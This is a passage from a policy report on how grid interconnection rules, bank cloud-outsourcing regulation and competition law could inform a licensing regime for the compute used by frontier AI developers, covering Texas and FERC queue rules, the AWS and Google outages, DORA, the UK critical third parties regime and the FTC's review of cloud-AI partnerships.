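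The utility commission's draft rule, described in Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections* (2026), would have accepted as proof of site control a deed, a signed option, or a signed lease running at least five years from the date the site was due to receive power. The draft also proposed a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per MW. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the commission dropped the fee when it adopted the rule in September and extended projects' deadlines for drawing power.

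A related process, Batch Zero, will divide the available grid capacity among the first group of projects. According to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026), each project in the main category gets a firm allocation and can ask to use more if it accepts interruptions. For example, a data centre that wanted 500 MW might get 300 MW firm and draw the other 200 MW only when the grid could spare it. A public programme with too few chips could similarly guarantee each developer enough for steady work and lend it more for experiments that can stop at short notice.

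### Whether speculative requests fell

The evidence on FERC's order is mostly prediction. In its explainer, FERC expects the deposits and site control to curb speculative requests but gives no figure for their effect. A FERC commissioner, in a statement reproduced in R Street Institute's *Docket No. RM22-14*, thought the measures would help but would probably not be enough on their own, and suggested planning new transmission lines ahead of demand.

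To enter Batch Zero in Texas, most projects had to provide evidence of site control, a notarised statement and, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), security of $50,000 per MW by July 24, 2026. In September ERCOT reported that 362 projects requesting 191.8 GW had qualified, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). ERCOT had excluded 373 projects requesting more than 300 GW.

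The filter therefore removed about half the projects and over 60% of the requested power. ERCOT warned that the numbers would change as it resolved disputes. Exclusion also doesn't prove that a project was speculative, since a serious developer may have missed the deadline or been unable to raise the security in time. Many of the projects that passed must also be doubtful, because together they requested about twice Texas's record peak demand.

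The total queue did not shrink either. ERCOT was tracking 438 GW of requests in June and 474 GW in August. These figures are a weak test of Senate Bill 6, because the commission had not yet adopted its detailed rule.

ERCOT had planned to check applicants' statements while it studied their projects. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a full audit of data centres and warned that projects that failed to disclose their owners, finances and water use could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT then had to check the statements before it classified any project. It said it would remove any project whose statement was materially false (Mondaq, *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*), and it expected the work to take several months. Honest applicants had to wait too, so a compute authority would do better to verify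 contracts from the start than to accept signed statements and audit them after a crisis.

### Who can afford the deposit

BIC Magazine's *Texas regulators pass plan to manage massive power use by data centers* quotes the commission's chairman as saying that the new process would show "who is serious" about connecting. A deposit also shows who has money, which is easy to confuse with being serious. How much the deposit favours large companies depends on how the regulator calculates it.

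| Payment | Small project | Large project |
|---|---|---|
| FERC's ordinary study deposit | 20 MW: $55,000, or $2,750 per MW | 500 MW: $250,000, or $500 per MW |
| FERC's deposit for the transitional group study | 20 MW: $5 million, or $250,000 per MW | 500 MW: $5 million, or $10,000 per MW |
| Texas security for Batch Zero | 75 MW: $3.75 million, or $50,000 per MW | 1,000 MW: $50 million, or $50,000 per MW |

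The clean-energy groups complained that the flat $5 million could keep out smaller projects and had little connection with their real costs. FERC had partly answered this in the original order, pointing out that only part of the money was at risk and that a developer could leave without penalty and join the next ordinary group, where deposits were lower. FERC later let applicants use surety bonds, in which an insurer guarantees the payment, as well as cash and letters of credit. Bonds help a small company that can satisfy an insurer but doesn't have millions to set aside.

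Texas charges every project the same amount per megawatt, which is fairer to small ones but hardly discourages the richest AI companies. At Epoch AI's ratio for Abilene, a megawatt supports about 833 H100-equivalents:

$50,000 ÷ 833 ≈ $60 per H100-equivalent

At $5 an hour, that is 12 hours' rent. A company about to spend billions on chips could easily post the security at several sites, while a start-up might struggle to post it at one. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) reports that the draft rule would have made customers forfeit about 80% of their security if they reduced or abandoned a project. That would deter duplicate requests more, but it would also punish a small developer whose financing fell through. The requirement to disclose duplicates seems better designed, because it costs a start-up almost nothing and applies directly to a rich company that files five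 requests for one data centre.

### What a compute authority could borrow

| Rule | What the applicant can show | Compute equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| EU operating licence | One aircraft, owned or on a dry lease | One cluster that the developer owns, or leases and runs |
| US section 135.25 | One aircraft, owned or under an exclusive agreement for at least six months | One large cluster reserved for six months, with no use by its owner |
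| FERC site control | Ownership, a lease, an option or another exclusive right for the life of the plant | Contracts or options for 90% of the planned compute at application, and for all of it later |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Ownership, a lease or another accepted interest, plus a financial commitment | A contract, a deposit and disclosure of similar applications |

None of the four rules requires ownership. The aviation rules are the better model for a safety licence because they identify who is responsible. The electricity rules suit the allocation of scarce chips or sites with power, where an applicant that wins a share it can't use keeps that share from someone else.

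A licensing rule that accepted options, as FERC does, would need care. An option to buy a field is good evidence of control because the field already exists and the option holder can usually complete the purchase without anyone else's help. An option on chips that Nvidia has yet to make, in a building that has no power, is much weaker evidence. The data centres in Denton and New Mexico were not ready on time even though their contracts had been signed.

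The required length of a contract should also depend on its purpose. FERC can ask for land rights that last as long as the power station because land doesn't wear out, whereas Anthropic leases its racks for five years. A better rule for compute would require perhaps six months for a training run and several years for a promised public service. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX would meet neither standard once either side could leave on 90 days' notice, but its long contracts with Google and Amazon could meet both.

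In Texas, the applicant is whoever asks for the grid connection, which may be the data centre's developer rather than the AI laboratory that will use the machines. The developer can therefore supply the deed, permits and financial security itself. A compute authority could accept the same documents from a cloud company on its customer's behalf, so that a laboratory renting from several suppliers would not have to buy land or chips just to complete its application.

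## Banks and cloud outages: rules for firms that rent their computing

Many banks now rent computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply Anthropic and OpenAI. A bank's regulator has to worry about the bank losing access to that computing, even years after it opens. Regulators in the EU and the UK let banks rent, but they hold the bank responsible for any failure and have begun to supervise the largest suppliers directly.

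### Two October outages

On October 19 and 20, 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had an outage of about 14 and a half hours in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Two copies of a program were updating the address at the same time. One had fallen behind and replaced the new settings with old ones. The other then deleted the old settings as out of date, leaving the database with no address.

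Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual servers had lost contact with many of its physical machines. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once and became overloaded, and AWS had no established procedure for this. New servers did not start normally again until the afternoon. Servers that were already running kept working throughout, so a training run on reserved machines could probably have continued if it didn't need the database or any new servers.

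The outage disrupted Lloyds Banking Group's online services, the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the British tax authority's website, according to Financial Institutions News. IBTimes Australia's *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025* reports that the outage affected over 1,000 companies. Early estimates of the direct losses varied too widely to be of much use, from $38 million to $581 million.

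Exactly a year later, one of Google's three London zones lost power. Google Cloud (2026) explains that one of the building's two supply cables was disconnected for repairs when the other failed underground. The backup generators should have started while the batteries carried the load, but their controller checked only whether a cable was live, not whether it was connected to the building. The disconnected cable was still live, so the generators never started.

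The batteries ran out at 7 a.m. Staff switched to a standby supply, and the computer halls had power again by 8:20, but most customers' services did not return until 1:08 p.m. The sudden power loss had interrupted storage devices, and engineers had to let them recover before restoring traffic.

Some customers tried to move to the other two zones and failed, partly because there was not enough room. Three zones of equal size can absorb the loss of one only if each is normally no more than two-thirds full:

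3 × ⅔ = 2

A Google cloud outage disrupted logins, card payments and cash withdrawals at Revolut, which has about 13 million British customers. Lloyds and HSBC had problems too. According to CNA's *Europe's financial regulators query Google over cloud outage that hit banks*, Google described the site of the outage as a "third-party facility". Revolut depended on Google, which depended on another company's building, so a test of who owned Google's servers would have missed the part that failed.

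Renting can also help when a site fails. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and that customers moved their work to other Amazon sites. A company that owned only one data centre, in Bahrain, would have had no other site to move its work to.

### Whether owned machines fail less often

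Companies that run their own machines have long outages too. A mainframe software failure at Barclays in early 2025 disrupted online banking and payments for several days. In November 2026, Microsoft's own email service was down for almost 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reports that a software defect introduced in July had gone unnoticed until heavier traffic triggered it.

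Individual cases can't show which arrangement fails more often, and the available statistics don't settle it. The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, found that outside providers, including telecommunications and colocation companies as well as clouds, accounted for about two-thirds of publicly reported outages over nine years. But *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) describes an institute survey in which no more than 10% of 403 respondents named a third-party service as the most common cause of their own outages.

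The press is far more likely to notice when a large cloud fails than when one company's private data centre does. The survey went to data-centre operators and suppliers, which may rent less computing than other companies. Neither figure allows for how much computing each group runs, which makes a great difference. Suppose outside providers really do cause 67% of all outages. If they run half of all services, they fail about twice as often as companies that run their own:

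(67 ÷ 50) ÷ (33 ÷ 50) ≈ 2

If they run 80% of services, they fail about half as often:

(67 ÷ 80) ÷ (33 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.5

Donnellan and colleagues warn that their collection of public reports is not representative and is useful mainly for following trends. Their surveys are better evidence about causes. Of 98 operators that had a sufficiently serious outage in the previous three years, 87% said that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. This may be easier to say afterwards than to act on beforehand, but it suggests that a regulator would learn more from how well a site is run than from who owns it.

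Even less is known about the large sites used to train AI. Donnellan and colleagues write that it is not yet well understood how often these sites fail or why. Some companies built them quickly, using designs from cryptocurrency mining with relatively little backup equipment, although newer sites seem to have more.

### Interruptions in training

Meta published unusually detailed figures for its own cluster in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta attributed about 78% of these interruptions to hardware:

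54 × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours between interruptions

The run was still productive more than 90% of the time. The software regularly saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state, and could usually restart from the latest one without much human help. If chips failed at the same rate in a cluster of 100,000, the run would stop about every half hour:

3.1 hours × 16,000 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.5 hours

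Developers have become better at recovering from failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese internet company, reports a three-month training run on 9,600 chips that was productive 97% of the time.

Owning a chip doesn't make it fail less often, but a renter has to worry about how quickly the supplier will replace it. At Meta's rate, a training run would have stopped four or five times during the AWS outage. It could have recovered each time if the developer had spare servers already running, but it might have stayed stopped if the developer had to start new ones.

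### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers both the systems they own and those they rent. Under Article 28, a firm that uses an outside technology supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations.

Each firm must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and mark those that support "critical or important" functions, such as payments. Before signing a contract for one of these functions, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on that supplier for other things. Article 30 then prescribes terms for the contract, under which the supplier must:

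- let the firm, its auditors and its regulator inspect the service and the premises;
- meet precise performance targets and report problems that could affect them;
- test its own emergency plans and take part in the firm's security tests;
- keep providing the service for a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere.

The firm must be able to end the contract if the supplier seriously breaks the law or the agreement, if the supplier's handling of risk proves weak, or if the arrangement prevents the regulator from supervising the firm properly. For critical functions, the firm needs an exit plan that identifies an alternative and explains how to transfer the data and the service to another supplier or back to the firm's own machines. It must test and review this plan.

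DORA also requires most firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Firms that regulators select must also undergo a simulated attack by skilled testers at least every three years, usually on live systems.

These requirements also apply when a bank uses a technology company in its own group. DORA's preamble states that such a supplier is not automatically less risky than an outside one, although the bank may have more control over it. An equivalent rule for AI would require DeepMind to document its arrangements with Alphabet, including the conditions under which Alphabet could give DeepMind's chips to someone else.

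The registers also show regulators which suppliers many firms share. On November 18, 2025, the three European financial supervisory authorities used them to choose the first "critical" providers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The 19 they chose include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, which also reports that the authorities considered how easily firms could replace each provider. The list also includes data-centre operators, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

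One of the three authorities leads oversight of each provider. It can demand information, inspect sites and recommend changes. A provider that refuses to cooperate with the authority's inquiries can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but a provider that rejects one has to explain why. As a last resort, national regulators can order the banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

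### The UK's critical third parties

The UK reached a similar arrangement more slowly. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that banks' growing reliance on a few cloud companies could make the financial system less stable unless regulators oversaw those companies directly, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). Parliament provided the powers for this oversight in 2023. Detailed rules followed in January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only after the Treasury designates it a critical third party.

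The Treasury had not designated any critical third parties when AWS failed that October. Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to ask why AWS had not been designated (Computer Weekly, 2025). In January 2026 the committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

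Companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups came under the regime on July 13, 2026. Their main duties include testing how they would cope with severe disruption and reporting incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. They must also send the regulators a self-assessment every year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

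British regulators can make and enforce rules for these suppliers, a more direct power than the EU's recommendations. But that power covers only four suppliers, far fewer than the EU's list, and none of them is primarily a data-centre landlord. When a building that Google did not own lost power in October 2026, the British regulators had to approach the problem through Google. The EU's longer list has an advantage in such cases, at least when it includes the landlord.

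According to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the oversight covers only services that support the financial sector. The four designated groups supply much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but the regime gives British financial regulators no power to inspect that supply for the developers' benefit.

### Responsible for a building it cannot enter

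Under both regimes, a bank may rent its computing but remains responsible to its customers. The regulator also deals with the supplier, because a single bank has little influence over Amazon or Google.

Neely (2026), in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, points out that Revolut answers to its customers for machines that it doesn't control and can't easily supervise. Audit rights help only a little, since a bank's auditor might read Google's generator procedures without discovering that the controller was wired to the wrong side of a switch. Partly for this reason, regulators chose to oversee suppliers directly, so they can ask a supplier to prove that its generators start.

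The October outage, just over three months after the British designations, shows that oversight does not prevent failures immediately, but it is too early to conclude that oversight doesn't work. Google had tested the generators on October 14, less than a week before the outage, and disconnected the cable to repair problems that the test had found. Google had not caught how the controller behaved with one cable disconnected. It has since corrected the controller and run a full transfer test, and it is checking similar sites. A regulator could require other suppliers to run that kind of test before they have an outage.

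### Three objections

Exit plans may be impossible to carry out when a bank most needs them. When customers left one of Google's London zones, the others ran short of capacity, and a rush from Google to Amazon and Microsoft would probably cause a much worse shortage. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told AFP that only Google, Amazon and Microsoft can handle British businesses' data at scale, according to Khaleej Times' *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026). A bank might also find that its replacement rents from the supplier it is trying to leave. Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one (quoted in ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*).

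An exit plan and an emergency backup serve different purposes. A bank uses an exit plan when a supplier raises prices, breaks the contract or slowly runs out of money, and the required transition period gives the bank time to move. For a sudden failure, the bank needs a backup already running elsewhere. Neely reports that Monzo, another British digital bank, has built a separate backup bank for this purpose. An exit plan is weakest when a supplier goes bankrupt overnight, because the supplier can't keep a promise to continue service if there is no money for electricity.

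Concentration is harder to address, because rules about contracts don't create new cloud companies. Demanding requirements might even favour the largest suppliers, which already have compliance staff. With direct oversight, regulators accept that banks will depend on a few companies and try to make those companies safer. Better information would also help, since only 39% of the operators that Donnellan and colleagues surveyed included systemic risk from third parties in their assessments.

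Firms also have to pay for registers, audits and tests, and much of that cost is the same for a small firm whether its contracts are large or small. To limit duplication, British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate in overseeing the same suppliers, as Mondaq's *EU/UK financial regulators collaborate on oversight of critical ICT third party providers* describes. The benefits of the rules could be large, but nobody yet knows how much of the losses from outages they will prevent. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* cites an estimate of $300 million to $500 million in insured losses from Microsoft's November outage alone.

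### What a frontier developer could copy

Most of the terms in bank contracts would make sense for compute, and none requires the developer to own anything.

| Term in the bank rules | Version for a frontier developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Register of contracts | A list of every compute contract and amendment, with the chips, building, landlord and exit dates | The list would be commercially sensitive |
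| Audit and access | The regulator or an independent auditor can enter the supplier's site | Several customers may share the site |
| Transition period | The supplier continues service for perhaps a year after giving notice | Suppliers will charge more or refuse |
| Tested exit plan | The developer restarts a small job from a checkpoint on another supplier's machines | The test doesn't show that enough chips would be available |
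| Incident reports | The supplier tells the developer and the regulator about serious failures | The supplier may be a competitor of the developer |

The register would cost little and be useful immediately, especially for agreements that change as often as Anthropic's with SpaceX. Comparing registers could also show that two developers with different cloud suppliers depended on the same landlord or gas pipeline.

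A transition period would do more for continuity, but it would also have greater drawbacks. If SpaceX gave its 90 days' notice, Anthropic could be short of compute for 9 to 15 months. A compulsory year of further service would cover most of that gap and turn Musk's informal promise of a reasonable "off-ramp" into a legal duty. However, SpaceX might not have rented out the machines on those terms. Anthropic would then have had fewer chips in 2026 in return for more certainty about 2027. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring long transitions only for computing that supports essential services, just as DORA's strictest terms apply only to critical functions.

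### Why a training run is harder to move

A payment system handles many small requests, and almost any suitable server can process one. A bank can keep a second copy of its accounts with another supplier, update it continuously and send payments there when the first supplier fails. The backup needs to run only essential services, so it can be much smaller than the main system.

A large training run needs thousands of chips that work together as one machine. Copying the model to a new site is the easy part. A checkpoint of Llama 3 405B would take up about 6.5 trillion bytes, at 16 bytes for each of its 405 billion weights, which is a common allowance for the weights and the other numbers that training has to keep. A connection carrying 100 billion bits a second could send it in about nine minutes:

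405 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 6.5 trillion bytes

6.5 trillion bytes ÷ 12.5 billion bytes per second ≈ 520 seconds

The developer would then need another 16,000 suitable chips that were idle and connected by a fast network, and suppliers have little reason to leave such a cluster unused. If the only available chips were of another make, engineers would also have to adapt the software and check that training still worked correctly. This would be easier for Anthropic, whose software already runs on four makes of chip.

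The developer could keep a second cluster in reserve, but that would rarely be worth the money. At $5 per H100-hour, 16,000 chips cost about $346 million for 180 days. A week's interruption wastes much less:

16,000 × $5 × 24 hours × 7 days ≈ $13.4 million

Considering rent alone, the reserve would pay for itself only if the main cluster were down for all six months. Waiting for the original site to recover is usually the sensible plan, and a developer that owned its cluster would face the same choice.

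The public also loses much less when training stops than when serving does. Users of the existing model may not notice a halt in training, and the run can continue from its last checkpoint. If serving stops, businesses that depend on the model stop working too. Serving is easier to move than training, because a developer can run copies of a finished model at several sites and send users to whichever are working. The developer does need enough spare chips to handle the extra traffic. A licence condition on continuity would therefore do more good if it applied to serving and left developers to decide how much protection their training runs need.

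Financial regulators may reach frontier developers through the critical third parties regime before any licensing law does. After the July designations, the Treasury Committee said that the government might need to bring specific AI firms under the regime as finance comes to rely on them, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). A designated developer would have to show British regulators that its service could keep running if its cloud supplier failed. Buying the data centre would not exempt the developer from the regime. Google and Amazon own most of their servers, and they are covered because banks depend on them.

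## Competition authorities: compute as an input controlled by rivals

Competition law sometimes requires a company to supply its competitors, but courts rarely order this, and a frontier developer that rents compute from a rival would probably lose if it asked for such an order today. Competition authorities have also studied the contracts between cloud companies and developers, and their findings help in judging how an ownership condition would affect the market.

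### When a company has to supply its rivals

In the early twentieth century a group of railway companies controlled every practical way of taking a train across the Mississippi at St. Louis. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered them to let other railways use the crossings on reasonable terms. From this and similar cases, lower courts developed the essential facilities doctrine. The usual statement of it comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), in which a new long-distance telephone company needed to connect to AT&T's local networks. The appeals court required MCI to prove that:

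- a monopolist controlled the facility;
- a competitor could not practically or reasonably build its own;
- the monopolist had refused the competitor the use of it;
- the monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

The Supreme Court has never adopted the essential facilities doctrine, and it explained its reluctance in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon to share its local telephone network with rivals, and a rival's customer sued under antitrust law because Verizon had been slow to fill the rival's orders. The Court rejected the claim, reasoning that companies have less incentive to build something if they must share it, and that judges are badly placed to set the price and terms of sharing. It also worried that negotiations between competitors could lead to collusion.

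The Court added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already order access. A legislature that made compute a condition of a licence therefore couldn't count on antitrust courts to make suppliers deal fairly, and would have to write that duty into the licensing law.

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the main case in which the Court punished a refusal to deal. A company with three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that owner tickets even at full retail price. Giving up profitable sales suggested that the company wanted to harm its rival. If SpaceX ended its agreement with Anthropic and left the chips idle, the facts would look similar. But SpaceX is far from having a monopoly in compute, and needing the chips for Grok would be a legitimate reason to take them back.

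The EU's test comes from *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted Mediaprint, a much larger publisher, to include it in its home-delivery service. The European Court of Justice ruled that a refusal would be unlawful only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in the newspaper market, had no objective justification, and concerned a service that Bronner could not do without. Bronner could do without home delivery by Mediaprint because he could use the post or sell through shops. He also had to show that a second delivery network would lose money even for a publisher as large as Mediaprint, not just at a small newspaper's circulation.

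An AI start-up would find this test very difficult to meet. It would have to prove that a company the size of its supplier couldn't profitably build another data centre, and several companies obviously can. Proving that the start-up itself can't afford one wouldn't be enough.

Later cases have limited how often the strict test applies. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021) the Court confined it to outright refusals, so a dominant company that supplies a rival on unfair terms can break the law even if the rival could manage without that supply. In 2025 the Court ruled that the test did not apply to Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app from the energy company Enel X work with Android Auto, because Google had opened the platform to other companies' apps. Google could still refuse for security or technical reasons and could charge for the work.

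A public cloud is open to outside customers too. On this reasoning, Amazon might not be able to rely on *Bronner* if it turned away one AI developer while serving others, whereas a company that built a data centre only for itself still could. The comparison isn't exact, because many apps can use the same software platform but two developers can't use the same chip at the same time, so a cloud company could often answer that it had no spare capacity.

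These EU rules apply only to dominant companies. Amazon has 28% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. EU courts presume that a company with half the market is dominant and seldom find dominance below 40%. A provider might still be dominant in a narrower market, such as large clusters available immediately. Even a developer that won its case might get access too late. Enel X first asked Google for access in September 2018, more than six years before the ruling, and Anthropic's rack leases last only five years.

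### What the FTC found in the partnerships

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC, which enforces American competition law, required all five companies to hand over internal documents. The evidence runs to September 2024, and the published version often conceals which company wrote a document. The developers have since found more suppliers, so some of the partnership terms in the report are probably out of date.

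Each cloud company invested in a developer that promised to spend heavily on its cloud. The FTC collected these publicly reported amounts.

| Partnership | Invested by the cloud company | Promised by the developer for cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any promise tied to the last $4 billion invested |
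| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Google was therefore due to get back more in cloud spending than it had invested. One cloud company noted in its documents that it risked little by building for its partner, since it could resell the machines or use them itself if the partner ran out of money. This helps explain why cloud companies built so much for young businesses. It also means such a supplier could end the relationship without being left with useless equipment.

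The developers got discounts, some much larger than the cloud companies advertised, as well as engineering help and access to business customers. In return, they gave up some independence. At least one had to tell its partner about important decisions in advance. At least one could not release a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud, and could not keep a substantially better version for its own customers.

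The cloud companies also learned a great deal about businesses that compete with their own AI laboratories. One saw its partner's weekly revenue, and at least one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. A document described one partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model was competitive. A supplier needs far less access than this to bill a customer or plan a data centre. But many of these arrangements came with the investment, so a developer that bought its own chips with a rival's money might have to reveal just as much.

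Other developers may have suffered more than the partners. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, which encouraged hoarding. In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it could not serve start-ups that needed many chips for a short time but could not commit to a long contract. Some developers waited months for chips that year.

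None of this proves that the partnerships broke the law. The FTC's staff wrote that judging their effect on competition was beyond the scope of the report, and that restricted access to compute for a partner's competitors was a possibility to watch. Two of the five commissioners also dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The report is good evidence of what the contracts allowed and what the suppliers hoped to gain, but weaker evidence of harm.

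### Britain and France

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships as possible mergers and blocked none of them. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell outside its powers because Anthropic's British business was too small. Two months later it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had long influenced OpenAI but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for compute.

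Merger law asks whether one company has gained influence or control over another. A developer can depend on a supplier that has no say in its decisions, so merger rulings leave open whether the supplier could cut the developer off or raise prices.

The CMA also spent nearly two years investigating cloud computing in general. In July 2025 it found that Amazon and Microsoft, each with up to 40% of British spending on cloud services, had significant market power. Customers seldom switched, partly because of "egress fees", which cloud companies charge to move data out, and technical differences between clouds. The CMA also considered the capital cost of data centres a structural barrier to entry (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*).

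A licensing authority should be careful about applying these findings to AI chips, because the CMA's conclusions about Amazon's and Microsoft's market power are about the ordinary cloud market. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* explains that AI chip rental was not yet significantly affecting competition in that market, because the two services are not substitutes and only a few customers, mainly model developers, rented the chips. The CMA did find high barriers to entry in chip rental too.

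The CMA did find one clear example of a supplier charging its rivals more. Microsoft's business software runs on other companies' clouds as well as its own, and the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026) reports that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of it than it charged its own cloud customers. Software isn't scarce in the way chips are, so Microsoft could not blame a shortage. Although the case concerns software rather than compute, it shows that the fear of repricing by a rival is reasonable.

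The CMA's investigators recommended considering Amazon and Microsoft for "strategic market status", which would let the authority impose binding rules on their cloud businesses. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose voluntary changes instead. Both companies agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for British customers that switch, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and Google's. The investigation's former chair called the voluntary approach sensible, while an executive at Civo, a smaller cloud company, warned that such promises are hard to enforce (The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*). In October the CMA reviewed the changes and concluded that the companies could do more (CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026)).

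In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, France's Autorité de la concurrence identified computing power as one of the main barriers to entry. It was concerned about developers' dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software, which works only with Nvidia's chips, and about chip suppliers' investments in cloud companies, such as Nvidia's in CoreWeave. Its recommendations included more public supercomputers, which private companies could pay to use, and closer attention from the European Commission to cloud services that sell access to AI models.

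### The EU's cloud investigations

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on large platforms, called gatekeepers, without requiring proof in each case that they have abused a dominant position. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers. In June 2026 it provisionally concluded that they should, although neither cloud met the Act's numerical thresholds (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It cited high switching costs and found that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud.

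At the end of November 2026 the final decision was still a few weeks away, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. If the Commission confirms its view, the companies will have six months to comply. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover (Maruccia, *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*). Amazon objects that the rules could make Europe less competitive. Microsoft complains that the Commission has overlooked Google's cloud. The Open Markets Institute, a campaign group that supports the designations, agrees that the Commission should investigate it (*Levelling the playing field for cloud services*).

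For AI developers, the most useful gatekeeper duty may be the ban on using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. The ban would probably stop Amazon's model builders from using records of how Anthropic uses its cloud. It is less clear whether it would cover information Amazon received as an investor.

The DMA would do much less about scarce chips. Its requirement to offer fair access terms applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to clouds. The Commission is separately investigating whether the Act's duties suit cloud services and how to deal with one-sided contract terms, according to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act cloud services and AI in focus*. It hopes to finish by about May 2027. Until then, a gatekeeper would have no clear duty under the Act to give an outside developer a fair share of its chips.

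### How an ownership condition would affect entry

An ownership condition would do more than exclude today's renters. It would also raise the amount of money a new company needed before it could train its first model. Suppose an H100 with its share of servers and networking costs $40,000. To buy the 16,000 chips that could reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 180 days, a developer would need:

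16,000 × $40,000 = $640 million

Renting them for that period would cost about $346 million at $5 an hour. Buying might be cheaper over several years because the buyer would keep the chips, but a new company would have to raise nearly twice as much before it knew whether its model worked, and it would also need a building with power. The CMA already considers the cost of data centres a barrier to competing in the cloud market. An ownership condition would extend that barrier to model development by law.

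Companies that already own large fleets of chips, such as Microsoft and Amazon, would benefit most, because they would keep the right to develop frontier models while OpenAI and Anthropic lost it. If the rule counted a parent company's chips as the developer's own, the renters' quickest way to comply might be to sell themselves to the powerful suppliers it was meant to protect them from. FTC staff found that at least some of the companies in the partnerships had recognised that such an acquisition was possible.

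Smaller cloud companies would also lose customers if frontier developers had to own their compute. CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda have built or planned large sites for these developers. Some of the new owners might rent out spare chips, as SpaceX does, which would partly replace the lost rental capacity. But those owners would be AI laboratories themselves, so a start-up would have fewer suppliers that didn't compete with it.

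### Whether buying chips brings independence

Supporters of an ownership condition could reply that short-term exclusion is worth it if developers end up independent of their rivals. When a developer relies on contracts, its supplier may decline to renew, charge more for the next batch of chips or serve its own laboratory first. Anthropic has warned investors about all three risks. Nvidia, by contrast, can't take back a chip it has already sold or charge more for it.

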